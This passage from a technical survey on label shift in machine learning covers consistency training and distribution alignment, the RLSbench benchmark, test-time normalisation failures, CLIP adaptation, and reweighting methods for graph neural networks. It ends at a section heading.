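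FixMatch adds 10.6 points without SwAV and 6.0 points with it, so consistency training helps by itself, but SwAV alone achieves almost the same accuracy as FixMatch alone. Together they reach 72.0%, close to the 72.6% of Cai and colleagues. The starting points differ much more. With SwAV features and source labels only, Garg and colleagues got 66.0% and Shen and colleagues up to 65.9%, against 56.7% for Cai and colleagues. The data splits and training details differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a better-tuned baseline would have made the 15.9-point gap much smaller.

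Across eight data sets, Garg and colleagues found that adding FixMatch to SwAV raised average target accuracy from 62.4% to 67.6%. When the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same population, the gain was only 0.8 points. They explain this with a model in which some features predict the class in both domains and others only in the source. Contrastive pretraining reduces the classifier's reliance on the source-only features but doesn't eliminate it. The classifier's predictions are then good enough that training on them as pseudo-labels removes the remaining reliance. The analysis assumes equal class ratios in the two domains.

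### An alignment step that assumes equal class ratios

The FixMatch in the table includes an optional step called distribution alignment, which Berthelot and colleagues had introduced in *ReMixMatch*. It adjusts the network's predictions on unlabelled images before they become pseudo-labels:

adjusted q(y) ∝ q(y) × p(y) / p̃(y)

Here q(y) is the predicted probability of class y for one image, p(y) is the class's share of the labelled data, and p̃(y) is the network's average prediction on unlabelled data over the last 128 batches. If the network predicts a class more often on unlabelled images than that class occurs in the labelled data, the step lowers its predicted probability.

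The formula has the same form as the reweighting formula for label shift, but it moves the predictions towards the source ratio. This is harmless when the source and target ratios are equal. But if the ratio of positives to negatives is 2:1 in the source and 1:2 in the target, and the network's average predictions on the target are correct, the step doubles the weight of positives and halves that of negatives. This multiplies the odds of a positive by 4, so an image with a 30% probability of being positive moves to 63% and its predicted label changes from negative to positive. If alignment fully succeeded, the network would label two thirds of the target positive and misclassify at least a third of it, as happens with exactly matched features and a perfect source classifier.

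On ENTITY-30 the assumption was true, and alignment raised FixMatch's accuracy from 68.5% to 72.6%. A quarter of FixMatch's advantage over the source-only classifier therefore came from a step that would have been harmful if the class ratio had changed. Cai and colleagues suggest that alignment helps the network learn features in which the subtypes are well separated and expand. A simpler explanation is that it supplied correct information about the target class ratio. Even without alignment, FixMatch was about 4.5 points more accurate than MDD, a distribution-matching method.

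The step can be repaired in principle. Berthelot and colleagues note that a better value of p(y), if known, could replace the labelled frequencies. That value could be a target class ratio estimated from unlabelled data, provided the estimate is accurate even when the appearance of the classes has also changed.

### Later theory asks for weaker connections

The expansion condition requires each source component to be closely linked to its target partner, while μ allows hardly any links between classes. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues argue in *Beyond Separability* (2022) that this is unrealistic when the domains are far apart. They read Cai and colleagues as requiring a photo of a dog to be more closely connected to a sketch of a dog than to a photo of a cat.

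Their counterexample uses four groups: photo dogs, photo cats, sketch dogs and sketch cats. Shen and colleagues had found that, with contrastive features, a classifier that learns dog versus cat from photos works on sketches, and one that learns photo versus sketch from dogs works on cats. The condition of Cai and colleagues explains the first result only if photo dogs are closer to sketch dogs than to photo cats, and the second only if they are closer to photo cats, so it cannot explain both. HaoChen and colleagues require only that photo dogs are closer to sketch dogs than to sketch cats, which is compatible with both results.

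Shen and colleagues explain why this can be enough for contrastive learning. Their example has four points: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. If alterations change only the class or only the style more often than both at once, contrastive training arranges the points in a rectangle, with style along one side and class along the other. A classifier trained on the sketches uses only the class direction, so it also works on the photos. If changing both at once is more likely than changing only the style, the clock photo can end up on the butterfly sketch's side and the butterfly photo on the clock sketch's side, so the classifier gets both photos wrong.

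The two domains can stay far apart in such features. On DomainNet, a classifier distinguishing the two domains had an error of 8% on SwAV's features and 14% on DANN's. Yet SwAV's average target accuracy was 44.9%, almost as high as the 45.8% that DANN reached with the same image alterations.

To check the conditions on real data, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two groups of altered images apart. A high error means the groups overlap and so are closely connected.

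| Groups compared | Living-17 | DomainNet | DomainNet, with CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same class, different domain | 36.6% | 27.4% | 4.6% |
| Different class, same domain | 21.4% | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Different class and domain | 19.6% | 25.1% | 0.5% |

Living-17 is the BREEDS benchmark for animals. Every column meets the weaker condition, since the last row always has the lowest error. The stronger condition, that the first row's error exceeds the second's, holds on Living-17 but fails on DomainNet in the middle column. This failure supports the objection, but the classifiers in the first two columns learned from few images, and Shen and colleagues warn that these classifiers' errors may overstate the connections. When they started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, the stronger condition held on DomainNet too. Whether the stronger condition is unrealistic on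 DomainNet therefore depends on how one measures it.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the connections between domains cause the transfer. On Living-17, they pretrained only on the images that were easiest for a domain classifier to assign to one domain, and so connect the two domains least. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

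HaoChen and colleagues prove their result for a simple classifier that averages the features of each source class and gives more weight to the directions in which the features vary most. On ENTITY-30, with features pretrained on both domains, this classifier reached 65.1% target accuracy, against 46.4% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. Changing only the final layer thus gained 18.7 points, more than FixMatch gained over the source-only classifier of Cai and colleagues. This again suggests that the apparent benefit of label propagation depends strongly on the choice of baseline.

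These later theories cover class ratios less fully than the theorem of Cai and colleagues does. Shen and colleagues assume equally many examples of every class in each domain. HaoChen and colleagues don't require equal ratios, but their result has no separate term like r. The class ratio affects it indirectly, because target examples have fewer connections to a class that is rare in the source. Both teams tested their methods on ENTITY-30 and Living-17, where the classes are balanced.

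### Expansion when the class ratio differs

Expansion is a condition on how the examples of a class are connected, and doesn't depend directly on how common the class is. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses this to defend pseudo-labels for rare classes. When the labelled and unlabelled data have different class ratios, many methods avoid these labels because they are often wrong. Under the theory, consistency training can correct some of the errors, so discarding the labels wastes information. However, the paper cites a version of the theorem that requires an expansion factor above 3, which is much stricter than the c > 1 required by Cai and colleagues.

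*COSMOS* (2026) applies the expansion condition to federated learning, in which many participants train models without sharing their data. The participants exchange only pseudo-labels, and the guarantee requires that not too many of these are wrong at the start. A changed class ratio can break this requirement. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) notes that a classifier fitted to the labelled data's class ratio may give wrong pseudo-labels on data with another ratio, and that training on them then reinforces the mistakes. It therefore estimates the missing labels and the unknown class ratio together by EM, so that each round's pseudo-labels reflect the current estimate of the class ratio in the unlabelled data instead of the ratio in the labelled data.

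## From 2023: image tests in which class ratios and appearance change together

The main test of label propagation kept the class ratio fixed, and most tests of reweighting kept the appearance of each class fixed. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) changed both at once, a setting called relaxed label shift, and tested 13 adaptation methods under the same rules.

RLSbench uses 14 datasets, of which eleven contain images, two contain tabular records and one contains online comments. Each has several domains, such as the different hospitals in Camelyon, a collection of tissue slides for detecting tumours. The image datasets include the four BREEDS datasets, whose targets can contain new subtypes. The 14 datasets give 56 pairs of source and target. In most datasets, one target is a held-out part of the source, so only the class ratio can differ in that pair.

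### Drawing the target class ratio

The source keeps its original class ratio throughout, because developers can often choose their training data but seldom the population that they will meet later. For the target, Garg and colleagues draw a new ratio from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter for class y is

β_y = α × p₀(y)

where p₀(y) is the class's original share of the target. They then sample target images to match the draw. A smaller α gives a more uneven ratio. With α at 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, plus the unaltered target, and two random seeds for each, the 56 pairs become 560. A fifth of these keep the original ratio.

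For two classes that were originally equal in size, α = 0.5 makes both parameters 0.25, and in most draws one class makes up nearly all of the target. The table gives the probability that the larger class exceeds a given share of the target.

| α | Above 67% | Above 90% | Above 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 29% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 58% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 78% | 41% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 62% | 34% |

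At α = 0.5, the smaller class makes up less than 1% of the examples in a third of draws. The change from 2:1 to 1:2 in the running example is mild by comparison.

Draws are even more skewed with more classes, because the parameters add up to α regardless of the number of classes. ENTITY-30 has 30 classes of 3.3% each. After a draw at α = 0.5, a randomly chosen target image belongs to a class that makes up, on average, 68% of the target, and most of the other classes almost disappear. This comes close to what *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) calls extreme label shift, where some classes exist in only one of the domains. The α values in RLSbench also differ in meaning from those in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, which gave each of the 10 classes the parameter α, so α = 0.1 there corresponds to α = 1 in RLSbench.

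### Most methods fall below no adaptation

Garg and colleagues subtracted a source-only classifier's accuracy from each method's accuracy on the same target. Comparing raw accuracies across draws would be misleading, because a draw may favour an easy or a hard class.

On images, adaptation often helped when the class ratio changed little or not at all. Its advantage shrank at α = 1, and at α = 0.5 every method except Noisy Student did worse than the source-only classifier. Tabular data showed the same pattern. On the comments, DANN did worse as the shift grew, while CDANN (called CDAN in the previous sections) and simple pseudo-labelling were less sensitive to it.

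Noisy Student labels all the target images, trains a network from scratch on them and the source images, then repeats the process once. It may avoid the worst failures because its pseudo-labels don't change during a training run, but it gains little. Averaged over all image datasets and class ratios, it reached 69.7%, against 68.9% for the source-only classifier.

That source-only figure is higher than in earlier publications, partly because Garg and colleagues gave every method the same strong image alterations. Without them, the source-only classifier averaged 66.0%. On ENTITY-30, the alterations alone raised its accuracy from 62.6% to 69.8%, a larger gain than any method added on top of them.

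Two methods designed for changed class ratios did no better. SENTRY trains the network to be more confident about a target image if its predictions on altered copies of the image agree, and less confident if they don't. It averaged 66.1%, and training was unstable for networks that had not been pretrained. IWDAN, which weights source images by an estimated class ratio while matching features, averaged 70.8%, compared with 70.9% for plain DANN.

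The IWDAN result is hard to reconcile with the gains of 6 to 9 points that Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported. They had tested milder class ratios and used target labels to pick the best point in each run. Garg and colleagues also point to the fading influence of loss weights in large networks. But that better explains why weighting the label loss has little effect than why weighting the domain loss does, and the domain loss weights had given IWDAN nearly all of its earlier benefit. Nobody has run the two set-ups side by side, so the cause is still unknown.

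### Three ways to fail

The counting argument of 2016 to 2020 shows a limit on methods that match feature distributions. If the source is balanced and the target is 95% positive, matching the distributions exactly means that the source and target error rates add up to at least 45%.

Self-training, by contrast, fails because its first pseudo-labels come from a classifier fitted to the source ratio. In the running example, the source classifier labels 47.5% of the target positive when the true share is 33.3%, and 36% of those positive labels are wrong. Keeping only predictions with at least 95% confidence, as in the original FixMatch, makes 93% of the positive pseudo-labels correct but raises the positive share of all pseudo-labels to 54%. This happens because the source model is more often confident about the class that was common in the source. Each further round then trains on this distorted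 ratio. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, describes a related problem in which pseudo-labels inherit biases from the source labels and can amplify them.

Methods in the third family adapt a trained network at test time, usually through batch normalisation. Batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. BN-adapt replaces the source means and standard deviations with those of the target, which requires no labels. If one hospital's slides are darker than another's, BN-adapt can remove the difference. But a feature's mean also depends on how common each class is.

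Suppose the feature follows the two normal curves of the running example, with means of +1 and −1, and the source is balanced, so the classifier's threshold is the source mean of zero. In a target with 95% positives, the mean is 0.9. BN-adapt in effect moves the threshold to 0.9, so the classifier misses 46% of the positives. Accuracy falls from 84% to 56%, even though each class looks the same as it did in the source.

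*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) shows that, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the adapted network became less accurate as the target kept fewer classes. Accuracy fell below 50% when only one class remained. Leaving the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers unadapted kept accuracy high even then, but leaving the first layers unadapted didn't help. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which many classes share, while later layers respond to features of particular classes.

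Other methods follow the same logic. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) also reports that test-time normalisation occasionally fails catastrophically. It adapts only selected channels of the network and tests this on photographs and fatty liver diagnosis. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) instead trains an extra component before deployment. It finds that controlling bias in the batch statistics also matters, but that the normalisation layers designed for this are very sensitive to their settings.

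### Balance first, reweight afterwards

Garg and colleagues combine two existing corrections into a procedure that works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Resample the source so that every class is equally common.
2. At the start of each epoch, let the current network predict a label for every target image.
3. Resample the target so that every predicted label is equally common.
4. Train for one epoch with the chosen method on the two resampled sets, then return to step 2.
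5. After the last epoch, estimate the real target class ratio, normally with the regularised confusion-matrix method, from held-out source data and unlabelled target data.
6. Multiply each predicted probability by the estimated share of its class, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Steps 1 to 4 correct for the change in class ratios, so the adaptation method has to handle only the change in appearance. The resulting classifier is suited to equally common classes, so steps 5 and 6 adjust it to the target's actual class ratios. Because the source is already balanced by then, multiplying by each class's target share has the same effect as multiplying by w.

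The balancing is only as good as the predictions it uses. If a target has 950 vehicles and 50 people, a network that is right 90% of the time on each will label 140 images "person", but 95 of them are vehicles. Making the two predicted labels equally common lowers the true share of vehicles only from 95% to 84%, and it gives the mistaken "person" labels far more weight than before. If a class is missing from the target, every image given that label is a mistake. The estimate in step 5 assumes that p(x|y) hasn't changed, but in most of these tests it has.

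### What the correction gained, dataset by dataset

Even so, the correction often added 2 to 10 percentage points when the class ratio changed a lot, and made a difference of less than 0.5 points when it didn't change. The averages in the next table are smaller because they cover all five levels of shift, including the unaltered targets.

| Dataset | Source-only | Source-only, reweighted | FixMatch | FixMatch, reweighted | FixMatch, balanced and reweighted |
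| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 89.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 77.5% | 79.0% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| FMoW | 69.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.7% |
| Camelyon | 77.0% | 77.9% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| DomainNet | 50.5% | 48.2% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| ENTITY-13 | 80.1% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| ENTITY-30 | 69.8% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 71.2% |
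| Living-17 | 69.3% | 69.9% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 71.9% |
| Nonliving-26 | 63.9% | 64.5% | 63.0% | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| Office-Home | 59.4% | 57.9% | 65.5% | 64.9% | 66.1% |
| VisDA | 53.4% | 52.1% | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| Average | 68.9% | 69.0% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 74.1% |

FixMatch with both balancing and reweighting was the best method on images overall, though reweighting alone gave it the same average. Balancing helped BN-adapt more, raising its average from 69.7% to 70.8% by itself. When Garg and colleagues applied both steps at α = 0.5, BN-adapt and TENT, a variant that also adjusts the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident, often beat everything else. Both need little compute because neither retrains the whole network.

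Reweighting lowered the source-only classifier's accuracy by 2.3 points on DomainNet, 1.5 on Office-Home and 1.3 on VisDA. The domains in these three datasets are different styles of picture, so error rates measured on the source are a poor guide to those on the target, and the estimated class ratio is wrong. Reweighting did no such harm on CIFAR-10, Camelyon and BREEDS, where appearance changes less. It tended to hurt BN-adapt, TENT and Noisy Student slightly when the class ratio had barely changed. On images, adapting the network before estimating the class ratio usually improved the estimate, which is one reason to reweight last.

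Balancing hurt most clearly on FMoW, a set of satellite images from different years, where it lowered FixMatch's score by 3.5 points and DANN's by 3.7. No version of either method matched the reweighted source-only classifier there. On the comments, that classifier scored 89.1%, and the best adaptation method scored only 89.3%.

The gains at α = 0.5 should be read with care because high accuracy is easy to reach when nearly all of the target belongs to one class. With the two normal curves, a classifier trained on balanced data gets 84.1% right at any class ratio. If the target is 95% positive, reweighting the classifier with the true ratio raises its accuracy to 96.0%, but always answering "positive" would give 95.0%. The correction prevents nearly 12 mistakes per hundred images, but it lowers the true negative rate from 84% to 32%, which would be unacceptable to a hospital that cares about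 the rare class.

Results for a single pair of domains are also noisy. Garg and colleagues reran SENTRY and FixMatch on Office-Home with smaller training batches, which suit SENTRY better. These are the accuracies for training on product pictures and testing on photographs:

| Method | Original ratio | α = 10 | α = 3 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FixMatch | 71.4% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
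| FixMatch, balanced | 74.7% | 74.0% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 70.4% |
| SENTRY | 78.1% | 78.0% | 75.1% | 71.7% | 65.3% |

SENTRY leads by several points at the original class ratio but trails by ten at α = 0.5, so a benchmark with stable class ratios would have given a misleading ranking. However, balancing also appears to hurt FixMatch at α = 0.5, contrary to the general trend. With 65 classes, a few of them dominant, the test sets can be tiny. For product pictures tested on product pictures, SENTRY's accuracies at the two lowest values of α were 83.3% and 87.5%, or about 5/6 and 7/8.

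### Does label propagation suffice alone?

FixMatch had the highest average accuracy of the uncorrected methods, but when class ratios shifted severely, at α = 0.5, it fell below the source-only classifier. This is consistent with the theorem of Cai and colleagues, whose error bound grows with r, the largest factor by which any component's share increases. If a class of ENTITY-30 goes from 3.3% of the source to 80% of the target, r is 24. With the values used earlier, the bound is then 120%, which is no guarantee.

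On average over the four BREEDS datasets, where label propagation first did well, FixMatch beat the source-only classifier by only 0.7 points without correction and 1.8 with both steps. On ENTITY-30 the uncorrected gain was 0.1 points, compared with 15.9 in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Changed class ratios explain only part of this difference, because two of the four ENTITY-30 targets contain the same subtypes as the source, the source-only classifier was also trained with strong alterations, and none of the networks had been pretrained on the target images.

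Still, FixMatch without any correction averaged 73.4% on images, more than CDANN with both steps (72.3%). Spreading labels handles the change in appearance better than matching features does, but the class ratio still needs a separate correction.

### Methods that never see the target

Often no target data are available when a model is trained. Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms for this situation on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. Because the target is unknown, the algorithms can only optimize for the worst mixture of groups, which consists entirely of the group that the classifier classifies least accurately. The natural measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group.

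Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of shift. In class imbalance, the type that concerns class ratios, some classes are rare in training. Attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation are both forms of within-class shift. In the first, an attribute such as a patient group or a setting is rare in training, and in the second it is absent. In spurious correlation, an attribute is correlated with a class in training but not in later data, as when most waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water.

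They then split each network into its features and its final classifier, and rebalanced the training of one or the other. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Part rebalanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

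The result for class imbalance is what the theory of label shift would suggest. If the features already separate the classes, the error comes from the position of the boundary, and retraining the last layer moves it. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with both class and attribute imbalance, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%, and drawing the classes equally often raised it to 74.3%. The gain was much smaller on Living-17, which tests on new subtypes of each class. Ordinary training reached 27.7% there, and the best algorithm reached 33.1%. A method that works when class ratios change may therefore do nothing for within-class shift.

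Higher worst-group accuracy also came with lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class. A clinic that looked only at worst-group accuracy would not notice the extra false alarms.

### Choosing a model without target labels

Training produces a series of candidate models, and researchers can't directly tell which is best without target labels. Garg and colleagues stopped each run when accuracy on held-out source data was highest. Using target accuracy instead would have changed the results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. On images, this difference grew as the class ratio shifted further. Studies that use target labels to choose a model therefore overstate accuracy, especially when the class ratio has changed a lot.

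For methods that use no target data, Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules with an ideal rule that uses the worst-group accuracy on the test set. Choosing the model with the best overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal rule's on average, and 30.9 points below on CheXpert. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs class labels but no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points on average and 0.4 on CheXpert. This rule makes sense under pure label shift because overall accuracy is an average of the per-class accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them at any class ratio.

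Practice has been slow to change. *ProME* (2026) trains without group labels but still uses them in the validation set to select a model. *PAS* (2026) uses pretrained features to estimate a model's accuracy on the target before adaptation, but it frames the problem as covariate shift, so it provides no evidence about changed class ratios.

### A subpopulation missing from the source

A recent test combines the two meanings of subpopulation shift. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the data by class and background, and removes one of the four combinations from the source. In its main example, Waterbirds, the source has landbirds on land and water, but waterbirds only on land, while the target has all four combinations. The background is known in both domains, but the class is known only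 in the source.

The amounts vary between runs. In one, the source gets 70% of the landbirds on water and half of each group on land. Waterbirds then make up 7.5% of the source and 36% of the target, and the share of waterbirds on water rises from zero to 81%. The ordinary label-shift correction fails because waterbirds as a class look different in the target. Matching feature distributions could also fail, by pairing the unseen waterbirds on water with the landbirds on water. Ying and colleagues call this "collapse"; they argue that it could happen but don't test it.

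They assume that each combination of class and background looks the same in both domains. On land, where the source has both classes, the problem is then ordinary label shift, and maximum likelihood gives the new ratio. On water the source has only landbirds, but that is enough to recognise them:

p_T(landbird | x, water) = s × p(x | landbird, water) / p_T(x | water)

Here s is the share of landbirds among the target's water images. A classifier that separates source from target water images gives the ratio of the two densities, up to a known factor. An image of a kind much more common in the target than among the source's landbirds probably shows a waterbird. Determining s requires a region of the feature space where landbirds on water occur and waterbirds on water never do. Otherwise, a large group of unusual landbirds and a group of waterbirds could produce the same data.

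In most settings, this method had higher accuracy and F1 scores than both the unadapted classifier and a label-shift correction that ignores the background. Each setting was tested across 50 random splits, with features from pretrained networks. The advantage was clearest when the source had many landbirds on water. When either land group became very small in one of the domains, the method could do worse than both alternatives. Features from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, improved all three approaches, especially the two simpler ones.

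However, someone has to know which class is missing. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a target whose labelling standard did not include one of the tumour subtypes. The class-ratio estimators and detection procedures tested in the paper did not detect this from the data, and the paper concludes that the correction has to come from the documentation of the patient group.

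If there are no target data either, another option is to generate images of the missing groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses 287 extra images to train a model to separate birds from backgrounds, then generates new training images. Its tests include a version of Waterbirds with no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land.

### Vision-language models

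Models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes, like "a photo of a dog", and need no training on the task. They have no labelled source domain, but their original training data still has a class ratio. CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, where some things are far more common than others. Every reweighting formula needs these proportions, p_S(y), but nobody knows them.

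*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by not using p_S(y). It requires an estimate of the target class ratio and assigns images to classes so that the totals match that estimate, while staying as close as possible to the model's own scores. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.8% on image tasks and 15.9% on text tasks. An error in the estimate carries over into the assignments.

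Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, estimate the ratio from the test images as they arrive. They assume CLIP's source classes were equally common and run EM with a Dirichlet prior. Average accuracy across 13 datasets rose from 55.6% to 58.2% with a small image network, and from 66.0% to 67.3% with a larger one. On ImageNet, the larger network's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.3%.

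Han and colleagues used standard test sets without altering the class proportions, so these gains don't show that the method copes with a changed class ratio. Their last step divides each class's probability by its estimated share of the target, but under their assumption of a uniform source, Bayes' rule requires multiplying by that share. Dividing can still help on a balanced test set such as CIFAR-10, where it raised the small network's accuracy from 71.6% to 77.5%. If CLIP predicts some classes too often there, their estimated shares will be too high, and dividing by them reduces the bias, much as distribution alignment does in FixMatch. On a target that really is 95% vehicles, the same step would turn a 90% probability of "vehicle" into 32%.

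*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) deliberately changes the class mix. It argues that the usual tests make unrealistic assumptions about the data. Its own test batches range from those with only one to four of the candidate classes to those with all of them. For example, a user might list a hundred animals as candidates but supply pictures of only three.

Such batches are difficult for methods that adapt CLIP by making its predictions more confident. *CLIPTTA* (Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of training can lead to class collapse, in which the model assigns nearly everything to a few classes. The paper instead uses a loss closer to the one CLIP was trained on, which consistently did better than the confidence-based losses on 75 datasets. Those tests did not focus on changed class ratios, but such changes make collapse harder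 to notice. When a model puts 90% of a batch into one class, we can't tell from the predictions alone whether the model has collapsed or the batch really is 90% one class.

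## From 2023: node classification when the class mix of a graph changes

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations. Node classification means assigning each node to a class, such as a paper's topic. Most node classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute a node's representation partly from its neighbours. When a class becomes rarer, its members also become rarer as neighbours, so the representations of nodes in every class change. A change in p(y) therefore changes p(x|y), which is assumed to stay fixed under label shift. In a collection of photographs, by contrast, removing half the cats doesn't change how the remaining cats look.

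### How a GNN combines neighbours

A GNN starts with each node's own features, such as the words of a paper's abstract, and updates them in layers. In each layer, a node receives its neighbours' current features, averages them and combines the average with its own:

new features of u = update(old features of u, average of the old features of u's neighbours)

In message passing, each layer of a graph neural network (GNN) updates a node's features using the average of its neighbours' features. A small trained network, the same for every node, computes the update. After three layers, a node's features depend on everything within three edges, and a final classifier turns them into class probabilities. Some GNNs add up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them, or give some neighbours more weight than others.

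Message passing helps when connected nodes tend to share a class, as they do in citation graphs. If a paper's abstract is ambiguous, the papers it cites may make its topic clear. But the mix of topics among the cited papers also depends on how common each topic is.

### From 3:1 to 1:3 with the same edge probabilities

*Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Graphs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a synthetic example with two classes, A and B. The ratio of A to B is 3:1 in the source graph and 1:3 in the target graph. In both graphs, the probability of an edge between two nodes is 0.08 if they belong to the same class and 0.02 if they don't.

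In the source, a class A node's neighbours come from class A and the other class in the ratio 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06 to 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, so on average 92% of them are class A. In the target, the ratio is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 to 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015, so on average only 57% are class A.

Suppose a feature averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and every node has many neighbours. One round of averaging then gives the following values.

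| Node | Class A neighbours, source | Average, source | Class A neighbours, target | Average, target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | 92.3% | +0.85 | 57.1% | +0.14 |
| Class B | 42.9% | −0.14 | 7.7% | −0.85 |

A classifier that uses only these averages would put its threshold at +0.35, halfway between the two source values, and make almost no mistakes on the source. In the target, class A nodes average +0.14, below the threshold, so the classifier would label nearly every node B and its accuracy would fall to 75%.

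Label-shift correction doesn't help here. The source confusion matrix shows a nearly perfect classifier, so the estimator treats the target predictions as correct and gives an estimate of zero class A nodes in the target. Reweighting would then multiply every class A probability by zero. A real GNN also uses each node's own features, so it would usually do better than this, but the correction still assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, which is no longer true.

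### StruRW: weighting edges by edge probability

The first remedy addressed a related problem, in which the edge probabilities themselves change. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, named this conditional structure shift, a change in the distribution of edges given the classes of all the nodes. Citation habits can change this way when a field becomes more interdisciplinary.

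Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why a single GNN for both graphs can fail. Classes 0 and 1 are equally common, and some nodes have no features, so the GNN has to classify them by their neighbours. In the source, class 0 nodes have an even mix of neighbours, while class 1 nodes have fewer from their own class. In the target, class 1 nodes have the even mix, while class 0 nodes have more neighbours from their own class. An even mix therefore indicates class 0 in the source but class 1 in the target. They prove that a one-layer GNN shared by both graphs, with matched feature distributions, has a target error of at least 25%. A GNN that treats the graphs differently can bring the error close to zero as the graphs grow.

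Their method, StruRW, changes the source graph during training so that its neighbourhoods resemble those of the target. It multiplies each message from a class j node to a class i node by

B_T(i, j) / B_S(i, j)

where B(i, j) is the number of edges between the two classes divided by the number of possible pairs. The source values come from the labels and the target values from pseudo-labels, which StruRW updates as training proceeds. Because pseudo-labels can be wrong, a setting λ controls how far each weight moves from 1 towards this ratio.

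In a synthetic test with three equally common classes, Liu and colleagues set the probability of an edge between nodes of the same class to 0.02 in both domains, and between nodes of different classes to 0.016 in the source and 0.002 in the target. An unadapted GNN reached 36.5% accuracy, DANN 64.3% and StruRW 85.2%. The true labels of a fifth of the target nodes helped StruRW estimate B_T. On real citation graphs the gains were mostly small, but accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.2% in the transfer from ACM to DBLP, two collections of computer science papers.

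StruRW doesn't correct for a changed class ratio, which Liu and colleagues left to future work. Dividing edge counts by the number of possible pairs removes the effect of class size from the edge probabilities in B. In Wang and colleagues' graph, these probabilities are the same in both domains, so every weight is 1 and StruRW leaves the source graph unchanged. Their graph has no conditional structure shift by the formal definition, although neighbourhoods differ greatly between the domains.

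### Pair-Align: weighting edges by the mix of neighbours

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, a paper partly by the same researchers, compare the neighbours' classes directly. Their method, Pair-Align, gives an edge from a class i node to a class j neighbour the weight

γ_ij = (share of class j among the neighbours of class i nodes in the target) / (the same share in the source)

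For Wang and colleagues' graph the weights are

| Node | Weight of a class A neighbour | Weight of a class B neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | 0.571 / 0.923 = 0.62 | 0.429 / 0.077 = 5.57 |
| Class B | 0.077 / 0.429 = 0.18 | 0.923 / 0.571 = 1.62 |

With these weights, which only the source graph needs, source nodes of class A have an average of +0.14 and those of class B an average of −0.85, the same as in the target. A classifier trained on these source nodes would put its threshold at −0.35 and classify nearly every target node correctly.

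The expected number of class j neighbours is the size of class j multiplied by the edge probability, so up to a constant for each class i,

γ_ij ∝ [p_T(j) / p_S(j)] × [B_T(i, j) / B_S(i, j)]

StruRW has only the second factor. In Wang and colleagues' graph, that factor is always 1, and the large weights come entirely from the class ratio.

Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of correction works layer by layer. The proof assumes that the original node features of each class are the same in both graphs and that edges form independently given the classes. If the features of each class match in one layer, they also match in the next, provided that nodes of each class have the same mix of neighbours and the same distribution of neighbour counts in both graphs. γ corrects only the mix, but the number of neighbours matters much less with averaging. In a synthetic test, halving that number left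 an unadapted GNN at 99.0% accuracy.

However, weights can't add neighbours that a node doesn't have. A source node of class A with 13 neighbours has one class B neighbour on average, but about 35% of such nodes have none, so their weighted neighbourhood is still entirely class A. For the other nodes, one or two neighbours receive a weight of 5.57, which makes the average noisy.

### Two linear systems

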